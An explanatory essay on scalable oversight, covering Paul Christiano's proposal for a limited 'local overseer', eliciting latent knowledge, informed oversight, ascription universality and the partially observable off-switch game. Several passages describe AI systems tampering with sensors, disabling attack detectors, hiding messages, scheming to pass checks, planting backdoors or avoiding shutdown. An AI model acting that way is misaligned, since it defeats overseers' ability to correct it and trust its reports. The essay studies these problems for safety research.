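# Can a Limited AI Overseer Safely Buy Time for a Slower, Better-Informed Oversight Process?

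## Two kinds of oversight, and why one might start with the weaker

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than they are. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues defined it as the problem of using limited human oversight well when training AI models. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues focused instead on systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task needs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives both definitions and reports progress in limited settings, but no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production. The field still consists mostly of proposals, arguments and small experiments.

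An *overseer* is a person, an AI, or both working together to evaluate an AI's actions and decide which to reward, allow or stop. The overseer's decisions shape how the AI behaves during training and determine whether its proposed actions go ahead afterward.

Paul Christiano, the researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), has spent more than a decade on proposals that don't require an overseer to understand everything the AI understands. The first overseer only has to keep people safe and in control while they keep thinking, with or without AI help, until they understand enough to take over the large judgements themselves.

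### Why a better-informed AI is hard to oversee

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, points out that human supervision breaks down when an agent acts too fast for a person to review its work or operates outside the reviewer's expertise. Slower agents and better reviewers would help with these problems, but they would not help much when the AI has information that never reaches the reviewer.

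*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with the SmartVault, an imaginary building in which an AI guards a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the current camera footage and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. A search procedure then tries many sequences and picks the one whose predicted footage people rate highest. People cannot understand most of the sequences, but they can see whether the footage shows the diamond in place.

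A sequence of actions that swaps the diamond for a fake, or feeds the camera a false image, earns the same rating as one that stops the thief. The search can arrive at tampering without any intent to deceive, because it selects for good footage and tampering produces good footage. Yet the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation, or it could not have predicted the footage so well. It therefore contains information that the people rating the footage lack.

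One could train an extra component, a reporter, to answer questions from the predictor's internal state, using only cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues show why this may fail. A reporter that translates what the predictor represents into human terms will pass the training, but so will one that predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage. The two give the same answers on every easy case, so the training data cannot distinguish them, but their answers differ where tampering would fool a person. If the people labelling the data make mistakes, the second reporter scores better because it reproduces those mistakes.

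More cameras would catch more tampering, but the three researchers do not want to rely on adding them. This is partly because the approach may fail against sophisticated plans, and partly because people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

### The owner and her company

Suppose a woman owns a company and an AI runs it. The AI negotiates the contracts, moves the money, hires the staff and writes the plans. Every Monday she can check that nobody has harmed or threatened her, that the wages went out, that the AI stops when she tells it to, and that she could still dismiss it. Then the AI shows her a ten-year plan to close the shops, buy a factory and borrow heavily against it. She has no idea whether the plan is good, and she may not even know whether she would want what it leads to.

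Christiano described a less fortunate version of this owner in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. His default picture of an AI future gone wrong was a person who is very rich on paper and keeps giving instructions, but nothing she asks for quite happens and she can never find out who to hold accountable. He thought it fair to compare misaligned AI to a bad employee, as long as you imagine ten bad employees for every human.

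The owner's Monday check is already exposed to the SmartVault problem, because she reads her bank balance on a screen that the AI could alter. But she understands the question "is the money in the account?" and would recognise the right answer at once if she had the AI's information. Getting an AI to answer such questions truthfully is called *narrow elicitation*. The ten-year plan raises a different problem. Christiano and colleagues observe that judging very long-run outcomes may take concepts that nobody has yet, such as those needed to decide whether some alien form of life has moral value.

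A *local overseer* can judge the near-term, understandable consequences of an AI's actions, but not the long-run value of those actions. An example is the owner with her Monday checklist, together with any tools that help her fill it in. The *global process* is the slower deliberation that should end up better informed than the AI and able to judge the long-run questions. In the company, this is the owner learning the business and finding out what she wants from it over many years, along with her advisers, heirs and perhaps some AI assistants. A *handoff* transfers a class of decisions, such as approving ten-year plans, from the local overseer to the global process or to AIs acting for it.

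Christiano and colleagues argue that the local half of this is within reach because the safety questions stay easy while things go well. Once it has become debatable whether people are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong, so the overseer can treat the ambiguity as a warning and never needs to rule on borderline cases. This clever argument accounts for much of the appeal of starting with a weak overseer, but it has a hole, which they acknowledge. Someone could steer the owner's opinions a little each week, by means she does not understand, and she would still mark every item on her list as satisfied.

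The value of the owner's checks also depends on what kind of AI she is checking. An AI is *corrigible* if it helps its overseers to correct, retrain or stop it. Christiano's 2017 essay *Corrigibility* uses the word broadly, for an AI that also keeps people informed, helps them clarify their preferences and leaves them in effective control of their resources. He expects that an AI need not get this exactly right at first, because even with only a rough idea of what the owner wants, it can predict that she would like it to improve that idea and to stop when she presses the stop button. Small errors would then tend to shrink. He contrasts this with an AI that accepts correction only because correction serves its own long-term goals. A slight difference between that AI's goals and the owner's is enough to make them adversaries.

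In the same essay, Christiano reports an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doubts that corrigibility learned from examples would last. A system that seemed corrigible while it was less intelligent than people might reconsider the principle it had learned as it became more intelligent, and act on it in some extreme way. Christiano replies that corrigibility would shape how the system reasons, rather than being a rule it could reconsider. But he grants that learned corrigibility does not protect against the general unreliability of learned behaviour.

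The most worrying case is *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well under oversight so that it can pursue other goals later. A scheming manager would pass every Monday check until passing no longer mattered, so scheming is an obstacle to any handoff that relies on a good record. Christiano and colleagues say that even if the method of scoring actions were flawless, training on its scores could still produce an agent that performs well in training and seeks power once deployed.

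### The argument in five premises

Pieced together from Christiano's writings, the case for starting with a limited overseer runs as follows.

1. The overseer can judge whether people are safe and in control in the near term.
2. Near-term safety and control keep people able to deliberate.
3. Their deliberation comes to understand more than the AI does about the questions that matter.
4. It can then correct what the overseer got wrong.
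5. Nothing irreversible happens first.

If all five hold, the owner does not need to understand the ten-year plan today. Each needs a mechanism behind it, and some of these mechanisms are much better worked out than others.

Premise 1, that the overseer can judge near-term safety, depends on narrow elicitation and on two methods for strengthening a weak overseer. Iterated amplification gives the overseer copies of the current AI as helpers, trains a new AI to imitate the assisted overseer, and repeats the process. In debate, AIs argue against each other before a weaker judge. The usual standard for how strong the overseer must be is universality, which roughly means that the overseer should be able to learn any information contained in the AI's computations.

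Keeping people safe this week lets them deliberate next year (premise 2) only if they do not fall behind competitors meanwhile. The owner could be safe and still lose all her customers to firms whose AIs nobody oversees. So her AI must also gather *flexible influence*, meaning resources and options that she can decide how to use later. In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano argues that an AI could learn robust versions of goals such as acquiring resources, or leaving its user in effective control, without resolving the cases on which human intuitions conflict. Such an AI need not be at a significant disadvantage in ordinary competition. The 2021 report simply assumes that an AI can keep people safe and reasonably happy fairly easily while it pursues complex plans for influence.

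The claim that deliberation overtakes the AI (premise 3) is the boldest of the five, because the AI will presumably be learning too. The argument for it relies on a chain of delegates, in which each person leaves the judgement to a slightly later and better-informed one, who may build new tools along the way, including other AIs. Christiano and colleagues do not promise that the chain ends well. They argue that people have always depended on their future selves to work things out, and that the question is basically the same with AI as without it. This is a fair answer to the worry that people may never become wise, but a weaker one to the worry that they may become wiser and still know less than the AI.

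Correction (premise 4) requires an AI that is still corrigible when people try to correct it, and some test of when those people have earned final authority. If the owner discovers in the sixth year that the factory was a mistake, the discovery helps only if the AI will change course when she tells it to.

Premise 5 is more important than its place at the end of the list suggests, because it makes mistakes under the other four recoverable. A wrong verdict on a Monday sets the owner back a week if she can reverse it, but otherwise she loses the company. Christiano told Filan that people may be unable to take back what they have delegated to AI, because nothing else may do the work comparably well and the AI systems may by then be able to refuse. He pictured a world of 10 billion people and 100 billion AI systems of human ability. Deliberation can also go irreversibly wrong, because a society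 that has talked itself into bad values is content with them and there is nobody outside it to order a second attempt.

The local overseer has to recognise irreversible actions in order to stop them. But whether a loan or a merger closes off future options is partly a long-run question, the kind the scheme is supposed to let her leave until later. She can refuse anything that might be permanent, but a company that never signs a long lease becomes less competitive.

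### From an imagined philosopher to real people

The idea began in a much more abstract form in Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for defining good outcomes indirectly, through what people would conclude after reflection. Christiano proposes placing a mathematical model of one human brain in a simulated environment with unlimited computing power. The simulated person would reflect for as long as necessary, with others if she likes, and then output a number, U, which the AI would try to make as high as it can. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares this to letting *n* be the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define and very hard to compute. The AI could pursue its goal without running the simulation if it had sensible beliefs about the result, for instance that the simulated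 person would give a low score to a world full of torture.

Christiano claimed only that this was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that did not obviously lead to terrible consequences, not that it solved the problem of controlling AI. In the online discussion *Formalizing value extrapolation*, one reader feared that the AI might consume the universe to compute the answer. Another doubted that a single person could build a simulated society from nothing while keeping her own values from drifting. Christiano himself suggested that someone who realised she was living in a hypothetical might change her mind about how much hypothetical people matter. A further objection, which bears directly on the later proposals, is that the AI has no moral guidance until the reflection yields an answer, and could do great damage while it waits.

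Approval-directed agents, which Christiano proposed in 2014, filled that gap. Such an agent takes whichever action its overseer would rate most highly if she thought about it at length, so it has guidance from the start and needs no theory of the good. But its decisions are only as good as her judgement. *Approval-directed bootstrapping* suggests a way to raise that limit. By thinking for a long time, a weak overseer can supervise an agent slightly smarter than herself, that agent can help her supervise a smarter one, and so on.

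In 2018 this idea led to two training methods, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises. Christiano and colleagues introduced iterated amplification, which builds a training signal for a hard question from answers to easier subquestions, and Geoffrey Irving and colleagues introduced debate. Both methods strengthen the current overseer and have little to do with long reflection.

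The 2021 report on latent knowledge returned to the idea of reflection, but with real people instead of the simulated philosopher. They live ordinary lives under an AI's protection, and their later selves settle the questions they cannot settle now. Christiano gave perhaps even odds that the report's central problem, eliciting latent knowledge, has a solution that works in the worst case. When asked about the work's purpose in *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, he said he would be happy if AI gave people the time, space and safety to find out what they want while preserving their options. He thought every proposal he had seen for replacing ordinary moral deliberation with AI was really bad.

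### Solving everything first, or never letting go

An older approach is to settle an AI's values before switching it on. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers a future AI whose goals take the form of a utility function, a rule that assigns a value to every state of affairs, and stresses how difficult such a function is to specify. If someone managed it, there would be no dangerous interim and little need for an overseer. The owner would write down in advance everything she could ever want from her company, and the AI would carry it out. But if her list were slightly wrong, a capable AI would still pursue it effectively, and would have no reason to accept corrections unless the list provided for them. Starting with a local overseer avoids the need to get the list right in advance, but everything then depends on the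 owner staying in control for a long period.

The opposite course is to keep the decisions with a person permanently. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes such a design for AI agents acting under legal authority. A component trained on the recorded decisions of a named, responsible person may refuse an action, narrow it or require further approval at the speed of the agent it watches, but only the person may approve an action. The design also allows a rule that the component run on a different model from the agent's, which makes collusion between the two less likely. In the company, an automated deputy could block a suspicious payment within milliseconds, but only the owner could authorise a payment.

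This has an advantage over any handoff, because when the deputy wrongly refuses something, the usual result is delay. But sooner or later the ten-year plan has to be approved, and approval from someone who cannot judge it adds little protection. She could turn down everything she does not understand, but how long she could keep doing so depends on what her competitors are willing to sign.

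## What an overseer must know: epistemic dominance and universality

An overseer's approval offers little protection if the AI knows something about the action that the overseer doesn't. Christiano's example is an AI that defends a computer system against attackers. The overseer gives it a high reward whenever the system appears to have escaped attack, so the AI can earn that reward by disabling whatever would have detected an attack. Closer watching may not help. An overseer could see every bit that crosses the network and learn almost nothing, because a sequence that looks innocuous can do a lot of damage.

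Christiano calls this the *informed oversight* problem, and the SmartVault example from Christiano and colleagues is a later version of it. The problem can arise even when the overseer is more intelligent than the agent. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a strong overseer B who rewards a weaker agent A. The agent produces an output y and receives a reward B(y), which should match y's true value, U(y). This works only if B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, which roughly means that A cannot predict where the reward is wrong. But A may have had thoughts while producing y that B never had.

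Suppose A must fill in a few squares of a Sudoku grid so that the rest can be completed. A solves the whole puzzle and submits part of its solution. B can solve the puzzle too, but the puzzle has many solutions and most of the ones B finds don't match A's squares, so B can't tell whether A's squares can be completed into a valid grid. Or suppose A must produce pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. If B can't detect hidden messages, it has to give clean and doctored pictures the same score, and A gains nothing by keeping them clean.

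The Sudoku case is easy to fix, because A can show B the completed grid. As a comment below the Arbital entry points out, there is no short proof that a cat picture is clean. There is a short proof when a picture isn't clean, but A has no reason to volunteer it. Most claims about safety are like the claim that a cat picture is clean. An AI manager can easily show that a contract contains a trap, but showing that it contains none is much harder.

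### Refusing what one does not understand

In an online exchange, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked Christiano why an overseer shouldn't give a low rating to any action whose reasons it can't follow. The agent would then be no more capable than its overseer, but stronger overseers could come later.

Christiano replies that some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, so an overseer who insists on understanding every action will never allow them. By the time she can understand one such action, the AI will have found more sophisticated ones that she still can't follow. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, he imagines an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument the overseer can't understand. She can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently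 give up a large range of things the AI could do. He also doubts that anyone could follow the rule "only accept actions we understand", since every action has some consequences we understand and others we don't.

Dai then suggested that the agent explain itself. Christiano objected that the overseer sometimes needs a hint about why an action is bad, and that the agent may know things through complicated regularities in its training data that no hint would convey. One could reward the agent for informative explanations, but Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that a good explanation sometimes lowers the overseer's opinion of the action. An agent that chooses both the action and the explanation can accept a lower score on one to gain on the other. It might also pick actions because they give it a lot to explain.

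Later in the exchange, Dai asked why the overseer couldn't rate an action as if she had thought of it herself. Christiano answered that someone who makes a sophisticated decision normally understands why it works. But he granted that people often rely on what has worked before in similar cases, and that this kind of reasoning is too useful to give up. Dai replied that such people don't always understand their own decisions either. For example, someone with a faulty attack detector might happen on a measure that fools it, see no attacks, and do more of the same. So part of the informed oversight problem exists without any AI, but an AI's powerful search finds measures like this far more reliably than a person would.

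### Saying what a computation believes

If refusal gives up too much and explanations are unreliable, the overseer has to know whatever the AI knows. In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano tried to make this precise by defining when a question-answering system A is better informed than a computation C, which might be a trained AI, the process that trained it, or any other program. He calls this property *ascription universality* and considers the definition preliminary.

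To compare what A and C believe, we first need a way to tell what each of them believes. For A, we can simply ask. If A answers that there are probably infinitely many twin primes, then A believes that. Asking fails for a system that answers dishonestly, or for a Spanish speaker questioned in English, but Christiano only needs it to work for the overseer, which people will build to answer questions.

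C may answer questions falsely or not at all, so he allows many ways of ascribing beliefs to it. One way is to show a chess program a position, assume it is trying to win, and infer from its move what it must think of the position. Another is to look at how a program's output depends on the facts. If a program outputs 1 for the number 113327, and would have output 0 if that number were composite, then in some sense it knows that 113327 is prime. One can also ascribe beliefs to part of a program, or separate beliefs to a program that behaves differently in different conditions.

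Christiano requires A to be better informed than C on *every* reasonable ascription, including rather crazy ones, rather than choosing between these methods. By "reasonable" he means that the ascription doesn't itself supply the knowledge. A program that prints "yes" to every question will do so when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but anyone who credits it with knowing the theorem has supplied that knowledge herself. He has no precise definition of "reasonable" and calls this the largest source of informality in the proposal.

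Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, objected to this step. He had argued earlier that an agent's preferences cannot in general be deduced from its behaviour, even by favouring simple explanations, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of preferences and irrationality. He thought beliefs had the same problem. A chess program that loses its queen may have misjudged the position, or it may have wanted to lose. An interpreter has to assume how the program is irrational, and so prescribes its beliefs more than discovers them.

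Christiano's reply to another reader partly answers Armstrong's difficulty. He said he doesn't assume there is a fact of the matter about what a system believes. If two interpretations of the chess program are both reasonable, A has to compete with both, and nobody needs to know which is right. Adding arbitrary beliefs to C, such as opinions on what pleases God, makes it no harder to compete with, because C is hard to match only where its own work makes its beliefs accurate. I think this removes the need for a unique interpretation, but we still have to decide which interpretations are reasonable, and Armstrong's difficulty returns there. If the reasonable interpretations leave out the one that captures an AI's plan to deceive, an overseer could satisfy the definition and miss the plan.

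### Dominance

A can be better informed than C without having a more accurate belief about every quantity. No realistic system could meet that standard, because even learning a true fact makes some beliefs less accurate. The owner of the company might learn that a large customer has paid early and raise her forecast for the month, but end up further from the truth because another customer goes bankrupt.

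Christiano therefore asks whose beliefs a particular observer would go by. Suppose the owner has assembled an audit team of people and AIs to oversee the AI manager, and is deciding whether to rely on it. The definition uses three sets of expectations:

- 𝔼 is what the owner herself expects.
- 𝔼¹ is what the audit team expects.
- 𝔼² is what someone has ascribed to the AI manager.

The team's beliefs dominate the AI's, from the owner's point of view, if for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ:

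𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

X is any quantity with fixed limits, such as next year's profit as a share of sales, or a value that is 1 if a plan causes harm and 0 if it doesn't. Φ is information about what the team and the AI believe, and the vertical bar means "given that". The left side is what the owner expects X to be given Φ, and the right side is what she expects the team's estimate of X to be given Φ. If the two sides are always equal, nothing she could learn about the AI's beliefs would make her depart from the team's estimate.

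"Nice" means roughly that Φ is simple to define and open in the product topology, so that when Φ holds, one can confirm it by checking finitely many of the beliefs to within some margin. Christiano includes the condition because paradoxes can arise when X concerns the beliefs themselves, as in "the team will give this claim a probability below a half". He calls it the minimum plausible condition and isn't sure the definition is exactly right.

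Now let the AI manager propose buying the factory, and let X be 1 if the purchase ruins the company and 0 otherwise. The team puts the chance of ruin at 5%. But the AI has been moving its other contracts beyond the reach of the company's creditors, and the best explanation of its conduct is that it puts the chance at 60%. Dominance requires that

𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X] ≈ 0.05, 𝔼²[X] ≈ 0.60] ≈ 0.05

The owner hears both figures and still says 5%. That would be sensible if the team knew why the AI was worried. Perhaps both had read about a lawsuit against the factory's seller, but the team also knew that the parties had settled.

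Suppose instead that the owner hears the AI's figure and changes her estimate of the chance of ruin to 30%. She has learned nothing else about the factory, so she must think the AI has noticed something the team missed. Dominance therefore fails. If the purchase brings in 10 million dollars either way and ruin costs 100 million, the team values the plan at 10 − 5 = 5 million and rewards it. The owner, who knows both beliefs, values it at 10 − 30 = −20 million.

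An overseer can be right nearly all the time and still fail this test. A team might judge 99 plans out of 100 correctly, while an AI knows which plan is the exception. The owner would do well to follow the team on a plan chosen at random, but the AI chooses the plans, and it can choose the exception every time. Good average accuracy is therefore not enough, so the definition covers every X and every Φ.

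### Overseers for computations of every size

No fixed overseer can dominate every computation, since there is always a larger one with more sophisticated beliefs. *Towards formalizing universality* therefore defines universality for a family of overseers, A[C], that grows with the computation C it oversees. The family is ascription universal, from the point of view of 𝔼 and in a given language, if A[C] dominates C for every C and every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to C.

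In the idealised version, A[C] depends only on how complex C is. For instance, one might hope that a debate of n rounds between perfect debaters dominates a fast computation with n − 1 rounds of alternating moves. In the practical version, A[C] also gets C itself as a hint. If C is the training of a neural network, the overseer might see the training data and the network's internal activity. Christiano doubts that a practical system would be universal unless its idealised counterpart were also universal, and he thinks none of the practical systems he lists is plausibly universal without a further mechanism.

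Christiano most often returns to an idealised overseer called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". HCH is an imaginary tree of people who each answer a question by passing subquestions to others like themselves, and iterated amplification tries to approximate it by training. A budget n limits how much consulting can happen. When a reader asked how much simpler C had to be than its overseer, Christiano gave two targets. The first uses max-HCH, a variant that can also call on perfect optimisation. Max-HCH with budget kn should dominate max-HCH with budget n, for some constant k greater than 1. The second is that HCH with budget kn and a well-chosen piece of advice should dominate HCH with budget n and no advice.

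He would like A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C, much as a universal computer can run any other computer's programs with a modest slowdown. The size of k matters a lot if overseers have to check other overseers, because ten layers of checking multiply the budget by about 2.6 when k = 1.1 and by ten billion when k = 10.

A universal overseer needs to know only the facts the AI can be said to know, so it would not have to reverse-engineer everything the AI does. Christiano's example is linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. He thinks it probably knows nothing its user doesn't, even though running it is far easier than working out the same line by hand.

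### From dominance to trustworthy rewards

Let U(a) be how good action a really is, on some bounded scale, and let the audit team reward each action with its own estimate, 𝔼¹[U(a)]. The AI prefers a to b because a earns more. Let Φ contain this fact, along with anything else the owner might find out about what the AI and the team believe. If the team dominates the AI, then

𝔼[U(a) − U(b) | Φ] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[U(a) − U(b)] | Φ] > 0

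The equality is the definition of dominance applied to the difference between the two actions. The right side is positive because the team scored a above b. So the owner also expects a to be better, even after hearing everything the AI believes about it. In the network example, an AI that disabled the attack detector would know it had done so. The overseer would know it too and would give the action a low reward. Weaker forms of universality require dominance only on a limited set of questions.

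The argument assumes that the AI will keep choosing what the team would reward, even in situations unlike any in its training. Suppose training has left the AI manager disposed to empty the accounts once payments no longer need the owner's signature. While her signature is still required, its computations may contain nothing about emptying accounts, so the team could know everything the AI currently knows and still miss this disposition. A universal overseer ensures that the rewards are sound, but not that an AI trained on them will behave well later.

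Christiano also warns that a search through enough computations may find one that happens to trick the overseer, and training is such a search. He proposes treating the whole search as C, which sets a considerably higher standard because the overseer must then dominate the process that selected the AI as well as the AI itself.

### Whose trust counts

Everything so far depends on 𝔼, the observer who does the trusting. Christiano accepts this dependence because he sees no workable alternative. He would prefer to define justified belief directly, but philosophers have long worked on that without producing what he needs.

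His defence is that people worry about AI because they expect something bad to happen. If dominance holds from their point of view, they no longer expect the AI to trick its overseer. They may be wrong, but the argument that worried them no longer works.

Dai asked whether "expect" here just meant a probability above one half. Christiano said he meant something much stronger. If C is scheming and A can't tell, then the scheming gives us no evidence that harm will follow. For instance, C might propose a computer design with a backdoor that lets an attacker take over. If the backdoor would work, A[C] knows about it. C could still succeed by luck if an assumption that A considered silly turned out to be true, but we would have no reason to expect that.

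Dominance also requires more than trusting the overseer over the AI. If Φ specifies only that the team's estimate of X is about 0.05, the equation requires the owner to expect about 0.05 as well, whatever she thought before, so the team has to know everything she knows. Christiano notes that a debate he judges himself may be universal from his perspective, but a debate judged by Alice cannot be unless he believes Alice knows everything he knows.

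One reader proposed a weaker requirement, but it also fails when the observer knows something the overseer doesn't. Under this version, once the observer has heard the overseer's estimate of X, learning more about the two sets of beliefs must not change her mind. In the company version of Christiano's counterexample, the owner has secretly chosen one of two factories, and X is the profit of the one she chose. The team doesn't know her choice, so it reports an average over the two. If she then learns what the team expects from each factory, she will revise her estimate, because she knows which figure applies.

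This is awkward for Christiano's own proposals. He doesn't expect HCH to be safe if its members can receive arbitrary messages, since some might make them behave badly. He would therefore limit them to short and simple inputs. But people who see only short inputs can't use everything they know, so the overseer they form cannot be universal from the standpoint of someone who can use all of that knowledge. One would have to judge it from a standpoint that deliberately leaves some of that knowledge out.

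Dai asked why anyone should trust that standpoint over their own. Christiano answered that you should be pretty happy if someone convinced you that, without knowing much chemistry, you would expect good results from an AI. He said the AI might still cause a disaster that any chemist would foresee, but overall you shouldn't expect a safety problem. He also agreed that this kind of result would be an artefact of a deficient definition, and said he expected to replace the definition before anyone relied on it.

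The reply about chemistry seems too relaxed to me, because an AI trying to get past its overseer would have every reason to look in the subjects that the impoverished standpoint leaves out. A credulous observer is also a problem. If she would believe her overseer whatever she learned about the AI, she satisfies the equation automatically. Unless the observer's trust was well founded to begin with, dominance does not show that the overseer deserves it.

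### Computations that are hard to dominate

*Towards formalizing universality* shows why an overseer can't simply ignore methods it doesn't understand. Its example is a program that takes labelled photographs, searches for a simple classifier that labels them correctly, and applies it to new photographs. We have good reason to believe the classifier even if we have no idea how it works, because it has a record of success. An overseer that ignored it would discard information we would want to use.

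The easiest case is a program that works by **deduction**. It starts from axioms, such as the rules of poker and the claim that Bob's eyes twitch when he lies, and derives correct predictions from them. HCH can follow the same steps, see that the axioms make the past results likely, and use Bayes' rule to raise their probability. If an axiom has a prior probability of one in a thousand and the results are 100,000 times more likely if it is true than if it is false, its probability rises to about 99%. HCH can then derive everything else that follows from the axiom.

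**Modelling** is harder. Suppose the program predicts events by simulating a room atom by atom, and Alice and Bob are in the room. HCH can learn by the same method that the physics is accurate. But the simulation arguably contains a great deal of information about Alice and Bob, all of it in the positions of atoms. To extract it, HCH needs a bridging hypothesis that connects facts about atoms with facts about people. Christiano hopes that finding this hypothesis is not much harder than finding the physics, because physics that explains so many facts about people must already encode part of the connection.

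He gives the most space to **alien reasoning**. He imagines a program that predicts whether the stock market will rise by filling in a large table of numbers. Each row and column secretly corresponds to a yes-or-no property of the world, and each entry acts like the probability that two properties hold together. The program imposes constraints that such probabilities must obey. For example, if properties i and j together imply k, the entry for i and j can't exceed the entry for i and k. The program then picks the table that satisfies all the constraints and has the largest determinant, a number calculated from all the entries, and reads its forecast from the corner.

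There is an argument for why this procedure should produce accurate beliefs, but Christiano assumes that the overseer doesn't have it, since finding the argument may be much harder than finding the procedure, and other successful methods may have no such argument. The overseer can easily learn from experience that the forecasts are good, but it is hard to learn what the rest of the table means and whether to believe it.

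He hopes the right interpretation will win because it explains both why the constraints hold and why the forecasts succeed. We would expect both if the entries stand for probabilities of particular properties and tables with large determinants tend to be more likely. Any other account would need a separate explanation for each. He calls this discussion pretty speculative, and it relies on a kind of Bayesian reasoning that nobody has formalised well enough to apply here.

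In the last case, a reasoner f designs **another reasoner**, g, and uses it with little testing. Since g has no record of success, any trust we have in it comes from f's good reason to think it would work. An overseer that dominates f knows that reason. Dominating g is the original problem again, but the overseer starts from a slightly better position because it also has f's knowledge. Christiano was tentatively optimistic about AIs that design other AIs, and much more worried about opaque computations that "just work".

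His organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), approaches such computations differently in its later research. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan. This is a tool that determines whether a model's outputs look good for the right reasons. It might detect that good camera footage was produced in an unusual way, which could be enough for the overseer to reject an action without knowing everything the model knew.

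### When the AI should let itself be stopped

Differences in information also affect whether an AI has reason to accept being switched off, even if it wants exactly what its owner wants. In the *off-switch game*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, an AI can act, shut itself down, or wait and let a person decide. Only the person knows her preferences. If she is rational, the AI never has a reason to avoid shutdown.

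This result assumes that the person knows everything the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2025), drop the assumption. In their example, a woman asks an AI to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, which are equally likely. The AI knows only whether the code it has written is of the legacy or the modern type, also equally likely. Running the code gives them both the same payoff:

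| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for her decision, she should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code has an average payoff of −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. Their overall average is then 1. It rises to 7/4 if she keeps to the same rule but the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The AI then takes the decision away from her half the time, which is justified by the payoff they share.

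Garber and colleagues prove that this need not happen if the AI's observations are redundant, meaning that they carry no information about the situation beyond what the person's own observations contain. There is then an optimal way to play in which the AI waits every time. A universal overseer would be in a similar position, because nothing the AI believed would add to what the overseer believed. They also prove that if the person's observations are redundant, there is an optimal way to play in which the AI never waits. If an owner knows less about the business than her AI does, the AI has a reason to consult her only if she knows something else that it doesn't, such as what she wants.

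Giving the human more information doesn't always make the AI defer more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, she can see only the first digit of the version number, and the AI waits for her decision whichever type of code it has written. When she can see the whole number, the best joint strategy is for the AI to act alone on one type of code, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Her extra knowledge lets the AI leave the difficult cases to her and handle the rest itself.

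These results describe optimal play in a single round, with a rational person, free consultation and a shared payoff. A scheming AI would not share the payoff, and an AI that acts alone to raise that payoff isn't necessarily doing harm. Garber and colleagues reply that the payoff may leave out some of what the person cares about, in which case an AI that avoids shutdown to increase it is still a concern. They also consider a person who ignores what she could infer from the AI's decision to wait. Better information can then make the outcome worse, so an AI that shares her goals could have a reason to keep her less informed.

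If the AI can tell her everything it has observed, there is again an optimal way to play in which it always defers. This is not guaranteed when communication is limited, and Garber and colleagues construct a game in which letting the AI send more messages makes it defer less.

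## Partial universality: an overseer competent only on some questions

Nobody has built a universal overseer, but the case for starting with a weak overseer doesn't require one. On Monday, the company's owner needs to know whether she is safe and in control, but she doesn't need to know everything her AI manager knows about metallurgy. "Partial universality" is a descriptive label for this weaker condition and has no agreed definition. An overseer has it if its beliefs dominate the AI's only on certain subjects, for certain kinds of computation, or for the near future.

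### Three limits

An overseer limited by subject might dominate the AI only on whether anyone has been hurt or any money is missing. It could still veto dangerous plans, but it could no longer rank plans, so it could not tell whether a factory is a better investment than a chain of shops. Even the veto is not fully secure, because a safety question can depend on any subject. Whether a warehouse will burn down depends on the chemistry of what is in it, and if only the AI knows that chemistry, it is also better informed about the risk of fire.

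The overseer's competence may also depend on how the AI reaches its conclusions. The overseer may be able to assess a step-by-step argument but not an opaque heuristic with a good track record. The safety argument then covers only the dangers that the AI recognizes through reasoning the overseer can follow. Training rewards whatever works, whether or not the overseer can follow it, so the AI may recognize some dangers only through opaque heuristics.

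An overseer with a limited horizon is reliable about the next day but not the next century. Small risks add up even if every verdict is right. If each week the owner approves a plan with a 0.1% chance of ruin, her risk of ruin over ten years is about 41%. She could set a stricter threshold, but that would not catch an action that cannot ruin her this week but makes ruin possible in the sixth year.

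### Spotting malign behaviour or knowing every fact

In another exchange, Wei Dai and Christiano discussed how much the overseer has to know. They began with Srinivasa Ramanujan, the Indian mathematician who arrived at many of his theorems by intuition. Dai guessed that to oversee a theorem prover that thought like Ramanujan, an overseer would have to reverse-engineer it. He found this discouraging because an overseer who understands everything in a model and corrects it little by little is in effect programming it by hand, and less constrained ways of building AI would probably outcompete this one.

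Christiano answered that an overseer may use an intuition just because it works. The overseer needs more than a track record only when the intuition reflects further facts that can't be checked against that record. Suppose the AI manager has forecast weekly sales correctly for four years. The owner's audit team may rely on next week's forecast without knowing how the AI makes it. But if the same process also implies that a supplier is about to fail, the sales record alone may not show whether to believe it. In the worst case, the process gives accurate forecasts to earn trust that it will later exploit. Its outputs don't reveal this, so the overseer has to know what the process is doing internally.

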